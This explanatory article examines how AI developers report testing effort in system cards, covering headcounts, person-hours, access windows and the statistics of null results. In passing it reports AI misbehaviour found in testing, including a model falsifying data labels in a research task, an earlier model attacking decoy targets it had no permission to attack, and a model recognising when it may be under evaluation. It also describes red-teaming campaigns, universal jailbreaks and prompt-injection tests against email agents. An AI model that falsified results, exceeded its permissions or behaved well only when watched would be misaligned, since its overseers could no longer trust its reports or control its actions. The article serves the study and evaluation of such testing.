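# How AI developers report the effort they put into safety: the figures in system cards and technical reports

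## System cards and what counts as safety effort

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model to report the safety tests it ran and the safeguards it put in place. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such documents, though not always under that name. Google DeepMind often calls its version a model card, as Samadi notes in *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (2026). Usage varies even within one company. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda to older cards and a "model card" for an image classifier.

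Most of a system card reports test results, such as how often the model refused a dangerous request or misled a user. Cards include much less about the work behind those results: how many people did the testing, how long they had, how much computing power they used and what the testing cost. That work is safety effort, and a published number that measures it is an effort figure. Effort figures are easy to misread, largely because developers have no shared rule for what to count in them.

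### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of a much shorter document, the model card. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed that anyone releasing a trained machine-learning model attach a record of one or two pages. The main concern was bias. Companies had put face-recognition systems into use that made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and buyers had no documentation that would have warned them. The proposed card had nine headings: model details, intended use, factors (such as the age or skin type of the people concerned), metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats. The paper included two example cards, one for a program that detects smiles in photographs and one for a program that detects toxic comments.

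None of the nine headings covers how much testing the developer did. The closest the proposal comes to an effort figure is pay: Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers to disclose who labelled the data and what they were paid, but in the separate documentation of the dataset. The format still spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed 32,000 model cards and found that having one moderately raised a model's downloads.

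A model card covers one model, but a product usually contains more than that. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gives the example of an image classifier that can flag harmful posts in one system and help generate recommendations in another, with different effects on users. Meta's pilot card explained how Instagram orders the posts in a person's feed, and Meta later released 22 cards on ranking across Facebook and Instagram. These cards were written for ordinary users and have little in common, beyond the name, with the system cards that now accompany large language models.

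OpenAI used the name differently, first for its image generators and then for its language models. In a footnote, OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* credits both model cards and system cards as inspiration and explains that "system" includes measures outside the model, such as usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* gives the same credit. This wider scope affects how effort is counted, because people who monitor for abuse after release are part of the system even though they never work on the model itself.

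A system card's reliability depends on the developer that writes it. *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) records that Mitchell and colleagues conceded this about model cards. Outside testing only partly changes this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's most capable broadly deployed model, describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in models, but OpenAI summarised the findings. When evaluators publish reports under their own names, they decide which results and testing conditions to include.

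Technical reports and risk reports are closely related to system cards. A technical report mainly covers how a developer built a model and how well it performs. It can also contain a system card, as when OpenAI (2023) printed the GPT-4 card inside the GPT-4 technical report, after the appendix. A risk report is narrower. In it, the developer argues from the test results to a judgement about whether the remaining danger is acceptable, sometimes using details that would help an attacker. OpenAI describes the safeguards chapter of the Astra card as the public summary of an internal risk report that informed the decision to launch. A company may therefore have effort figures that its system card omits.

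Company-wide safety policies set rules in advance for every release. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with such a policy, and California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish theirs. A policy may commit a company to testing, but a reader would look in the system card for a given release to find out how much testing took place.

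### Outcome, process and effort

Safety effort means the people, working time, computing power and money that go into making a model safe or checking that it is. An outcome measure is a numerical result from that testing. A description of process is an account, without figures, of what the developer did or how it organized the work.

The Astra card reports outcomes, processes and effort. The outcomes include a finding by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, that the model with its safeguards refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse. The processes include "stricter isolation", which OpenAI lists among the steps it took to secure the model during development. For effort, OpenAI estimates that one portion of its automated red teaming, in which programs search for ways to make the model misbehave, used 200,000 A100e GPU-hours, equal to the computing work of one Nvidia A100 chip running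 for 200,000 hours.

Samadi sorts the evidence in system cards differently, into numerical, qualitative and procedural. These categories help show what kind of evidence supports a claim, but they count both the refusal rate and the GPU-hours as numerical. To find effort figures, a reader has to check whether each number measures an input to the work or a result of it.

A figure given in hours can measure either safety effort or an outcome. OpenAI had Astra attack a web browser while its own experts supervised, and reports that the model achieved its first working exploit after 29 hours and adapted it to the official release in another 12. Those hours are an outcome because they measure how fast the model worked. The time the experts spent supervising would count as effort, but OpenAI does not report it alongside the result.

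Test sizes are harder to classify, but it is better to treat them as descriptions of the test and to reserve "effort figure" for the resources used. For example, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff to see how often Astra would overstep its instructions. Running them took computing power, but how much each task used, and how long people spent checking the results, can't be worked out from the number of tasks. Descriptions of effort without numbers are not effort figures either. In its short safety overview of Astra, OpenAI mentions that it monitors the released model "with significant compute cost", but gives no amount that could be added up or compared.

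### Four units and three levels

The number of people involved is the simplest figure to report and the least informative. According to its GPT-4 system card, OpenAI engaged more than 50 outside experts, but a reader cannot tell how much work they did without knowing how long each one spent.

Reported time can be either working time or an access window, and the two look alike in print. Working time is measured in person-hours, where one person-hour is one person working for one hour. An access window is the calendar time during which a tester can use the model before release. OpenAI reports that Apollo's testing of Astra lasted three days, which is an access window and could have involved any number of people.

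Computing power is converted to A100 equivalents because chips differ in speed. Money is the only unit that the other three can all be converted into, using wages and the price of chip time. It also gives the least information about the work, since a cheaper supplier lowers the figure even when the work stays the same.

Any of these units can measure effort on one model release, on a safety programme that serves several releases, or across the whole company. Apollo's three days belong to the release of Astra. In the same card, OpenAI describes a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists, or 400 person-hours if each day lasted eight hours. OpenAI held it to prepare for later models that might cross its highest threshold for biological risk, so those hours belong to the company's biosecurity programme, although they appear in the card for one model.

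Tools raise the same difficulty. OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, and used it to test both Astra and the previous-generation GPT-5.6. If each system card included the full cost of building GPT-Red, a reader adding the cards together would count it twice. If neither did, both releases would appear to cost less than they did. A developer can divide the cost between releases or report it once for the whole programme, and either is defensible as long as readers know which it did.

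### Accounting boundary and denominator

Suppose a developer announces that "100 testers" examined its new model. The announcement would be true if each tester spent one hour, for a total of 100 person-hours, or if each worked full time for a month (160 hours), for a total of 16,000.

The accounting boundary is the statement of what a figure includes and excludes. Here it would cover whether the 100 people are employees or contractors, whether someone who logged in once counts, and whether the total includes the engineers who fixed what the testers found. Suppose 20 engineers also spent the month on fixes. Counting them raises the reported effort from 16,000 person-hours to 19,200, even though the amount of work done is the same.

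The denominator is the total with which the figure is compared. If the testers were all employees working full-time, their 100 person-months would be about 1.7% of a year's staff time at a company of 500 people (6,000 person-months), and under 0.2% at a company of 5,000. The numerator and denominator must also cover the same group of workers. If the testers were contractors, their time would not be part of a total based on the payroll, so dividing by that total would not give their share of the work.

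### Work that is hard to classify

The definition of safety effort is easy to apply to a red teamer who does nothing else, but harder to apply to work that also serves another purpose. The largest example is training. OpenAI shaped GPT-4's behaviour mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer. OpenAI told its contractors to reward refusals of certain requests, and credits the method with making its models "significantly safer". But the method also trains a model to give ordinary users the answers they want, which any developer would pay for. A contractor might rank answers about cooking and answers about poisons in the same afternoon, and the wage bill would not show how much was spent on each.

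Additions made for safety are hard to count separately because the same work can also reduce needless refusals. For GPT-4, OpenAI added a classifier that rewarded the model both for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones. Safety work is even harder to separate in Astra's case. OpenAI describes alignment work running from the choice of pre-training data to the grading of answers late in training, and reports that the model became both safer and less prone to needless refusals.

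Developers can count dual-purpose work by two rules, which give different totals. A purpose rule counts everything the developer did to make the model safe or to check that it was. An extra-cost rule counts only what the developer would not have spent on a model built purely to sell. The purpose rule is easier to apply but tends to make the developer look better, since a company can give almost any improvement a safety purpose. The extra-cost rule is stricter but requires guessing what the company would otherwise have done. A developer can also count a fixed share of dual-purpose work, such as half, which is arbitrary but lets a reader reverse the calculation.

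The two rules can classify the same benchmark run differently. ExploitGym is a set of 869 challenges in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it to measure Astra's hacking ability, as part of assessing how dangerous the model could be. The computing power for those runs is safety effort under the purpose rule, but much of it may not be under the extra-cost rule, because a developer selling to security teams would want the score anyway. OpenAI then took some of the hardest challenges and planted decoy targets that the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. The decoy runs are safety effort under either rule. HealthBench runs can't be separated in this way, because each one serves to evaluate both parts of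 what OpenAI calls "health performance and safety".

For security staff, the main question is how much of their work to count as safety effort. If someone steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, the thief can run it without the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the twelve policies that METR examined include protection of the weights, so the industry treats this as safety work. But the security controls that OpenAI describes for Astra also protect customer data, as they would at a bank. It makes sense for a company to count the work of protecting weights and containing models if its records show that work separately, and otherwise to report security on its own line.

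Content moderators mostly work after release. At the time of GPT-4, OpenAI used human reviewers to enforce its usage policies and to check that its automated filters blocked the right material. This work counts as safety effort because a system card covers the system as well as the model. However, it fits better in a company-wide figure than in a figure for one release, because reviewers may handle traffic from several models at once and they keep working after the developer publishes the card.

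These choices change the count. For example, a hypothetical developer with 1,000 employees might have 20 full-time evaluators and red teamers, 30 people who work on training that makes the model both safer and more useful, and 50 security staff. It might also pay 100 full-time contract moderators, who are not employees.

| What the developer counts | People | Denominator | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
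| Evaluators and red teamers only | 20 | 1,000 employees | 2% |
| Plus half the training staff | 35 | 1,000 employees | 3.5% |
| Plus all the training staff | 50 | 1,000 employees | 5% |
| Plus security staff | 100 | 1,000 employees | 10% |
| Plus contract moderators | 200 | 1,100 employees and contractors | 18% |

The figure also depends on whether it covers one model or the whole company. If the 20 evaluators spent three months on one model, that release took five person-years of their time, while a company-wide count for the year would be 20 person-years. If the developer counted the moderators as safety workers but left them out of the denominator, the last share in the table would be 20%.

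## What an effort figure adds to a test result

A null result comes from a test that looked for a failure and found none. OpenAI reports several for Astra. For example, the model left every decoy target alone, and it never tried to get around a second model that had blocked one of its commands. The main argument for publishing effort figures is that readers need them to weigh results like these. A short or clumsy search will usually find nothing, whatever the model is like, so readers cannot judge a null result without knowing how big the search was.

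Apollo's tests of Astra show how much the number of runs can affect a result. Apollo gave the model a simulated research task and counted how often it falsified data labels. According to OpenAI, Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had stopped at 100 runs for Astra too, it would probably have seen no falsification, because a model with a 0.17% failure rate has about an 84% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. The card would then have reported no falsification, even though Astra does sometimes falsify labels.

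### The arithmetic of finding nothing

The 84% comes from a simple formula. If a model fails in a proportion p of trials, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n trials is (1 − p)^n. To turn a null result into a limit on the failure rate, set that chance to 5% and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When a test of n trials finds no failures, the 95% upper bound is the highest true failure rate that would still produce that result at least one time in twenty. For 100 trials it is 2.95%. The bound is close to 3/n unless n is very small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same bound to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful requests. A model that gives no harmful answer to any of them could still do so for up to 0.57% of such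 requests, or about one in 174.

Human red teaming often has no fixed number of trials. People work until they succeed or run out of time, so hours worked replace the number of trials in the calculation. If they make discoveries at a constant rate of λ per person-hour, the chance of making none in H person-hours is e^(−λH), and setting that to 5% gives an upper bound on λ of about 3/H. A team that finds nothing in 1,000 person-hours can rule out, at the 95% level, rates above about one discovery per 333 person-hours, while a team that finds nothing in 30 can rule out only rates above about one per 10. A system card that omits the hours could describe both results identically.

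Attackers can put in far more time than testers, so a rate of one discovery per 333 hours could still lead to many discoveries after release. Suppose that 1,000 people each spend ten hours attacking a released model, with the same skill and access as the testers. At that rate they would make about 30 discoveries, and anyone who made one could post the method online.

Null results still have value, and Kaur argues that critics of safety benchmarks have become too dismissive of them. If a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of requests, a clean result on 520 prompts divides the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 14, because a model with a 1% rate should have failed about five times. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result divides the odds by only 1.3. A tester needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5% when the failure rate is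 1%, but 29,956 when it is 0.01%. This is a problem when testing for catastrophic misuse, where even a very low failure rate matters.

### Four organisations and no qualifying jailbreak

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations try to jailbreak it, meaning to get harmful help from it despite its safeguards. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. The system card does not include how many testers took part, how many hours they worked or how many attacks they tried. The 200,000 A100e GPU-hours reported in the same chapter as this result were used for OpenAI's own automated red teaming.

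A reader cannot calculate the bound without H, and the published result is compatible with very different values of it. If each organisation put in 10 person-hours, the total would be 40, which would rule out only rates above one discovery per 13 hours. If each put in 1,000, the total would be 4,000, which would rule out rates above one per 1,333 hours.

OpenAI does describe the quality of the testing. The organisations knew its policies and safeguards from earlier launches, combined human expertise with automated methods, and could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attack. These advantages should make each hour of testing more productive, which is a reason to take the result more seriously than one from newcomers with ordinary access. Readers still need to know how long the testing lasted.

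The result also depends on what counted as a jailbreak. A jailbreak had to unlock behaviour that OpenAI's policies block while leaving the model able to do the task. For cyberattacks, OpenAI judged this partly with ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in a browser component that the model must learn to exploit. A method that unlocked less, or that made the model much worse at hacking, might not have counted. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with developing exploits, and the company added protections against them. These searches could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. OpenAI does not state whether any of these jailbreaks would have met the criteria for the outside organisations, or whether those organisations tested before or after the fixes. The null result therefore does not show whether testers found less severe jailbreaks,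 or how many.

### What counts as one trial

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often untrue in real testing. Tests that OpenAI added to the Astra card on 29 September illustrate this. They covered "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and can handle a user's email. In one test, GPT-Red wrote a malicious email and kept rewriting it in response to what the agent did. It made 2,638 valid attempts across 100 such chains, and none succeeded. In another test, the agent received 500 emails in each of 100 runs. Each run included 166 attacks, and again none succeeded.

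| Test | What counts as one trial | Trials without a success | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten emails | One attempt | 2,638 | 0.11% |
| Rewritten emails | One chain of attempts | 100 | 2.95% |
| Bulk emails | One malicious email | 16,600 | 0.018% |
| Bulk emails | One run of 500 emails | 100 | 2.95% |

Attempts in the same chain are related because each builds on the one before, and all the emails in a run reach the same agent. Counting chains and runs instead of individual attempts and emails is therefore more cautious, and it raises the bound 26-fold in the first test and about 160-fold in the second. The bounds also measure slightly different things, since a whole chain is more likely to succeed than a single attempt. Readers can therefore use the number only if the developer names the unit.

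Kaur applies the same rule to people. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last answer, has run one trial. A second trial has to start again with a different person, or at least with nothing carried over. By this rule, the four organisations that tested Astra may have run as few as four trials. With no successes in four trials, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is 53%, so their result could not rule out that a similar campaign would succeed half the time. Each organisation may have run more than one campaign, but the card does not report how many.

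Benchmarks have a milder version of the problem because they often contain many prompts written from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail those prompts together. In one of Kaur's examples, groups of 25 similar prompts with a correlation of 0.1 carry about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. If AdvBench had that structure, its 520 prompts would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, and the upper bound would rise from 0.57% to roughly 2%.

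Published results rarely include enough detail to make this correction. Kaur's example is the 2023 model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful output for 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not state how many were harmful, so a reader cannot work out how often a user would receive a harmful answer. In a preliminary review of nine documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact numerator and an exact denominator.

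### Six hours against GPT-5.5

For an earlier model, OpenAI did publish how long a discovery took. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak of the model's cyber safeguards, a single attack that works on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each. It worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts over several turns. The jailbreak took six hours of expert red teaming to develop.

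OpenAI then made several updates to the safeguards. The institute could not verify that the final version worked, because the version OpenAI gave it had a configuration problem. OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with outside red teamers, and reports that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from those campaigns. It does not report how many hours the campaigns took. Blocking known attacks does not show how long an expert would need to find another. The six-hour figure applies to the safeguards before the updates, and the card gives no matching figure for the launch version.

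Such a figure measures the time experts spent, but it is also a result, because it suggests how long a similar attack might take someone else. It also makes the first premise of the argument concrete. If experts could break those safeguards once every six hours on average, a three-hour test would have missed the problem 61% of the time, and testers would have needed 18 hours to reduce that chance to 5%.

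A single discovery gives only a rough estimate of the average time needed to find an attack. If the true average were 117 hours, a team would still have a one in twenty chance of succeeding within the first six. OpenAI does not state how many experts shared the six hours, or how long the institute spent on approaches that failed. The figure is evidence that a fast attack was possible, but it is a weak basis for comparison with a time for another model.

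The case also shows where the assumption of a constant rate fails. If 100 people each test a model for one hour and find nothing, the 3/H formula rules out rates above one discovery per 33 hours. But none of them would have had time to build a complicated attack that takes one person six hours. Experienced testers, on the other hand, may try their best ideas first and run short of new ones, so their last hundred hours add less than the formula assumes. The total hours are more useful when reported with the number of people and the length of their sessions.

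How much an hour of testing reveals also depends on the tester's skill and access. OpenAI argues that its testers can find weaknesses more easily than outsiders could because of what they can see of the safeguards. If so, a limit based on their work overstates how quickly an equally skilled outsider would succeed. But outsiders keep working after release, share what they learn and change their methods when a developer blocks one. A limit based on pre-release testing applies only to the methods testers knew at the time, and nobody can calculate in advance how much a new technique will raise the rate at which outsiders succeed.

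### Whether only outcomes matter

Given these problems, a critic might say that effort reveals little about safety and that developers should report only outcomes. Hours measure only what goes into testing. A company could pay for 10,000 hours from testers who never get past a model's first refusal and still look diligent, especially if the reported number became a target. Effort can also fall while testing improves. OpenAI notes that more efficient attackers such as GPT-Red let it test more effectively on the same computing budget.

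Kaur's analysis further supports the critic. How much a clean result shows depends on how much more likely the test was to succeed against an unsafe model than against an acceptable one. If the chances of success are 90% and 10% respectively, one campaign that finds nothing is as informative as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts for a harm that occurs 0.1% of the time. If they are 90% and 85%, five such campaigns are less informative than that one, because the testers were almost as likely to succeed against an acceptable model as against an unsafe one. These percentages are illustrative, but in general even a large amount of testing is poor evidence if it cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields, none of which is for hours, staff or money.

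The critic is mostly right about tests that find failures. The jailbreak of GPT-5.5 was real however long it took to find, and to judge SecureBio's refusal rate for Astra, a reader needs the number of requests more than the number of hours. But some failure rates depend on how hard the attacker tried. Gray Swan, a company that tests models against attacks, estimated that malicious instructions hidden in outside content would succeed against Astra in 8.5% of scenarios within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Readers need the number of attempts to interpret these rates, because allowing more attempts could raise them.

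The critic's position does not work for null results, because the outcome is the same whether the testers searched well or hardly at all. Hours help determine the probabilities that Kaur wants developers to report. Suppose skilled testers would break an unsafe model once every 100 hours on average, and an acceptable one once every 10,000. Finding nothing in 10 hours divides the odds that the model is unsafe by only 1.1, while finding nothing in 300 hours divides them by about 19. This calculation again assumes a constant rate, but a reader told only that there were "no jailbreaks" could not attempt it.

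The second premise of the original argument is somewhat too strong. A reader could do without the hours if the developer reported how often the same procedure succeeds against a model with a known weakness (a positive control). Astra's decoy test comes close to having one. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys in more than half of its runs, so the test can clearly detect the behaviour, which makes Astra's zero more informative. OpenAI could have asked the four organisations to spend the same time attacking an older, vulnerable model and published how many succeeded. Kaur writes that developers routinely build suitable reference models but almost never report the success rates. Hours are a cruder guide, but a developer that pays outside testers should already know roughly how many it bought.

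More hours or more prompts will not fix every null result, because a test covers only the kinds of input it contains. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' queries. Running more prompts of the same kind would tighten the bound for those prompts but leave ordinary use largely untested. The comparison does not show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks, since the queries came from ordinary users.

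A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Astra's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. According to OpenAI, Apollo concluded from this and from its short testing period that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. With more time, Apollo could have run more tests, but a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass all of them.

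## Tester numbers, hours worked and length of testing

System cards report the amount of human testing in at least five ways: the number of testers, person-hours, the access window, the number of attempts, and the time from finished model to release. They often give one where a reader would expect another. The number of attempts counts prompts, conversations or runs, whether a person or a program produced them. The time to release covers everything the developer did in between, including work unrelated to safety.

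### One campaign measured five ways

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports all three measures for one campaign, and they give different impressions of how much testing was done. OpenAI contracted 19 people with doctorates in biology to attack the model through its API, the interface software developers use, and look for jailbreaks that produced help with biological weapons. About half had already red-teamed OpenAI models this way, and OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology. They had ten days, worked about 380 hours in total, or about 20 hours each, and reported 46 potential jailbreaks.

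Nineteen specialists worked a total of 380 hours over ten days. They averaged 20 hours each, or two hours a day. One person working 40 hours a week would take nine and a half weeks to work as many hours. A reader who knew only the number of specialists and days, and assumed full-time work, would estimate 1,520 person-hours (19 people for ten eight-hour days), which is four times the real figure.

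OpenAI does not report how many prompts the testers sent during their 380 hours of work. If they averaged one every three minutes, the total would be 7,600, which a company could advertise as 7,600 attacks by expert biologists. If the finished model then waited two months for release, the company could also advertise two months of safety testing. Both figures are hypothetical, but either could be used to describe the same 380 hours of work.

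The rate of findings also depends on which reports are counted. Forty-six reports in 380 hours is about one every eight hours. But OpenAI judged that only three contained information of practical use for developing a weapon, or about one every 127 hours, and said its monitoring system would have blocked those three. The testers also shared their discoveries in a chat channel and built on one another's work, so the 46 reports were not all independent.

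### Headcounts, 2023 to 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and published two figures for its safety effort, more than 50 outside experts and six months, neither of which measures hours worked.

According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI began recruiting the experts in August 2022 from fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk. They used early versions of the model and later ones with unfinished safeguards, so the count describes testing during development more than testing of the released product. It also leaves out OpenAI's own staff, just over 60 of whom are listed in the report's credits as "OpenAI adversarial testers". Including them would roughly double the headcount, though many are also credited with other jobs, such as running benchmarks or building the systems that serve the model to users.

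On its product page, OpenAI wrote that it had spent the six months making the model "safer and more aligned". In the launch announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, the company said the work in this period had improved the model's factual accuracy, steerability and refusals. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* describes more than six months of work across the organisation after training ended. Fortune (2023) described the work as fine-tuning for safety and ease of use. The six months are therefore the calendar time OpenAI took to turn a trained model into a product, and red teaming was only part of that work.

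The start and end of the testing period depend on what counts as a finished model. OpenAI states that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before release, and has also said that the safety work lasted eight months. But it kept changing the model's behaviour throughout. It ran internal adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before release, having tested similar versions earlier. If the launch version counts as the finished model, it may have been released less than a week after it was finished.

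Meta's *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, July 2023) reported that more than 350 people had taken part in the model's red teaming. This count was broader than OpenAI's 50 because it included employees and contract workers as well as outside firms. The paper also reported how many prompts per person per hour drew an answer that broke Meta's rules. For the smallest model, this rate fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over successive rounds of testing and retraining. Meta needed a record of hours worked to calculate the rate, but it did not publish the total hours.

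OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports more than 100 external red teamers, who between them spoke 45 languages. They had access to the model from early March to late June 2024 and worked in four phases of 10, 30, 65 and 65 people. The phases add up to 170, so if the total was close to 100, many people must have taken part in more than one. Only in the last phase did they test final candidates for the product, using the iPhone app that customers would have.

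The GPT-4o red teaming campaign lasted four months in total, and OpenAI does not report how much time each phase or tester had. OpenAI launched the model for text and images on 13 May, while the campaign was still running, so the four months do not measure a delay before release. It could launch then because the red teaming was mainly about speech, which was released later. Outside testing of the API version was continuing when OpenAI published the system card in August.

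Some developers have published only the length of their testing. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes "a two-week red-teaming exercise" in which the Microsoft AI Red Team, an independent group that looks for weaknesses in the company's AI products, tested a small Microsoft model. The report gives no headcount or hours, but acknowledges that the model needs further red teaming across more scenarios and kinds of harm.

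### Published hours in 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic prominently published the hours its testers had worked. It had offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype set of classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours on this over two months, or about 16 hours each, and that none succeeded. The estimate covers freelancers' work testing one defence, not a whole model release.

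Anthropic then invited the public to attack a newer version. The defence failed after five days, more than 300,000 messages and an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Four people passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The system and the rules had changed since the bounty, so the two results do not show which version was stronger. The length of a test is also a poor measure of the work in it, since the public challenge took about a twelfth as long as the bounty but involved more hours.

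In the GPT-5 card that August, OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts. If the actual figures are only slightly higher, the average is about 12.5 hours per person. The earlier headcounts are hard to compare because hours per person can vary. If GPT-4's 50 experts had averaged 100 hours each, their total would have matched that of GPT-5's 400 testers.

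The total combines campaigns on planning violent attacks, jailbreaks, biological weapons and prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material that the model reads. OpenAI describes several of them separately, along with tests by other organisations:

| Testing of GPT-5 | People | Working time | Attempts | Access window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All external red teaming | Over 400 | Over 5,000 hours | Not given | Not given |
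| Violent attack planning | 25 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Biological jailbreaks through the API | 19 | About 380 hours | Not given | 10 days |
| Prompt injection | Two groups | Not given | Not given | Two weeks |
| FAR.AI | Not given | 80 hours | Not given | One week |
| Gray Swan | Not given | Not given | 28,367 | Not given |
| Microsoft AI Red Team | Over 70 | Not given | Almost a million conversations | Several weeks |

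No row is complete, and the missing figures matter. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, had the model for only three days less than the 19 biologists but worked about a fifth as many hours, roughly what two people work in a week. If the 5,000 hours include both of these campaigns, they make up about 9% of the total. OpenAI does not say how it divided the remaining 4,500 hours between biological weapons, where a single success could be catastrophic, and prompt injection. It also does not say whether the total includes the outside experts from Microsoft, its main commercial partner.

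Attempts cannot be converted into hours without knowing how people worked. Participants on Gray Swan's platform made 28,367 attempts and produced 277 high-quality jailbreak reports, a success rate of just under 1%. That is about 470 hours at one minute per attempt, or about 2,400 at five minutes. Microsoft's 70 experts could not have held almost a million conversations by hand, since that would be about 14,000 each. OpenAI explains that Microsoft used an automated tool, PyRIT, to reach that scale.

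When a report omits the number of comparisons testers made, readers can sometimes estimate it from the confidence interval. In the campaign on violent attacks, testers compared answers from GPT-5 and the older o3 without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5 safer 65.1% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval from 63.7% to 66.5%. For a simple proportion p, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side, where n is the number of comparisons. Solving for n gives about 4,450. A similar campaign on biological weapons produced a figure of 60.0%, with an interval from 53.2% to 66.9%, which implies only about 200 comparisons. These estimates are rough, because OpenAI adjusted the ratings for differences between users and conversations, but the roughly twentyfold gap suggests that much more comparison work went into violent attacks than into biological weapons.

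### The 2026 cards

For its 2026 models, OpenAI has published durations and numbers of attempts for particular tests more often than totals like GPT-5's. The GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, does not give a headcount or total hours for the company's external red-teaming campaigns. OpenAI writes that experts carried out "sustained" jailbreaking of the biological safeguards, but does not quantify this work. The only working time the card reports for an attack on the safeguards is the six hours that the UK AI Security Institute needed to develop its universal jailbreak.

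In that card, OpenAI also reports that before release it collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners on how they used GPT-5.5. Counting these partners as safety testers would inflate the total, because they were trying the product in their own work and OpenAI mentions them separately from its targeted red teaming. Some of their feedback may still have revealed safety problems.

For Astra, OpenAI gives many test sizes and reports that Apollo had a three-day window and that the biosecurity workshop lasted two days. For the other red teaming, it mostly describes the process, which consisted of regression tests that repeat jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer work, and new rounds of automated attacks.

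Outside evaluators' reports do not always give these figures either. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model's hacking ability, gives the size of its test suites: 226 challenges on real software and hardware, 10 long attack scenarios and 22 narrower tasks. It thanks OpenAI for enabling the depth of the evaluation, but does not state how long Irregular had access, how many staff took part or how many hours they worked. Those omissions matter little for the main finding, that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, but they matter more for the finding that neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category.

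### The *Financial Times* report

On 11 April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety testing. The article, by Cristina Criddle, relied on eight unnamed people familiar with the company's testing. They said that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models, compared with several months in the past. Some testers had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI released on 16 April. The sources said testers had six months for GPT-4, and one tester recalled that some dangerous capabilities came to light only two months into testing.

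OpenAI told the paper that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and that it was confident in its methods. It did not deny that testing had become shorter. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The article also raised the practice of testing an earlier version of a model than the one released, and OpenAI replied that the versions were basically identical.

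Part of the apparent fall in testing time since GPT-4 may come from comparing the length of the whole project with the time individual testers had access. The six months match OpenAI's own figure for the whole period of improving the model. An expert who joined in August 2022 could have had access for that long, but OpenAI's account of the red teaming gives no dates for when the others joined or stopped. The tester's recollection is better evidence that time matters. If some capabilities took two months to find, testers working in the same way for a few days would probably have missed them, though better tools might now find them faster.

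Five days after the article, METR published its own evaluation of o3 and said it had done the work in a relatively short time, using only simple software to help the model carry out tasks. This supports the article's account of o3, although "relatively short" doesn't specify how long the testing took.

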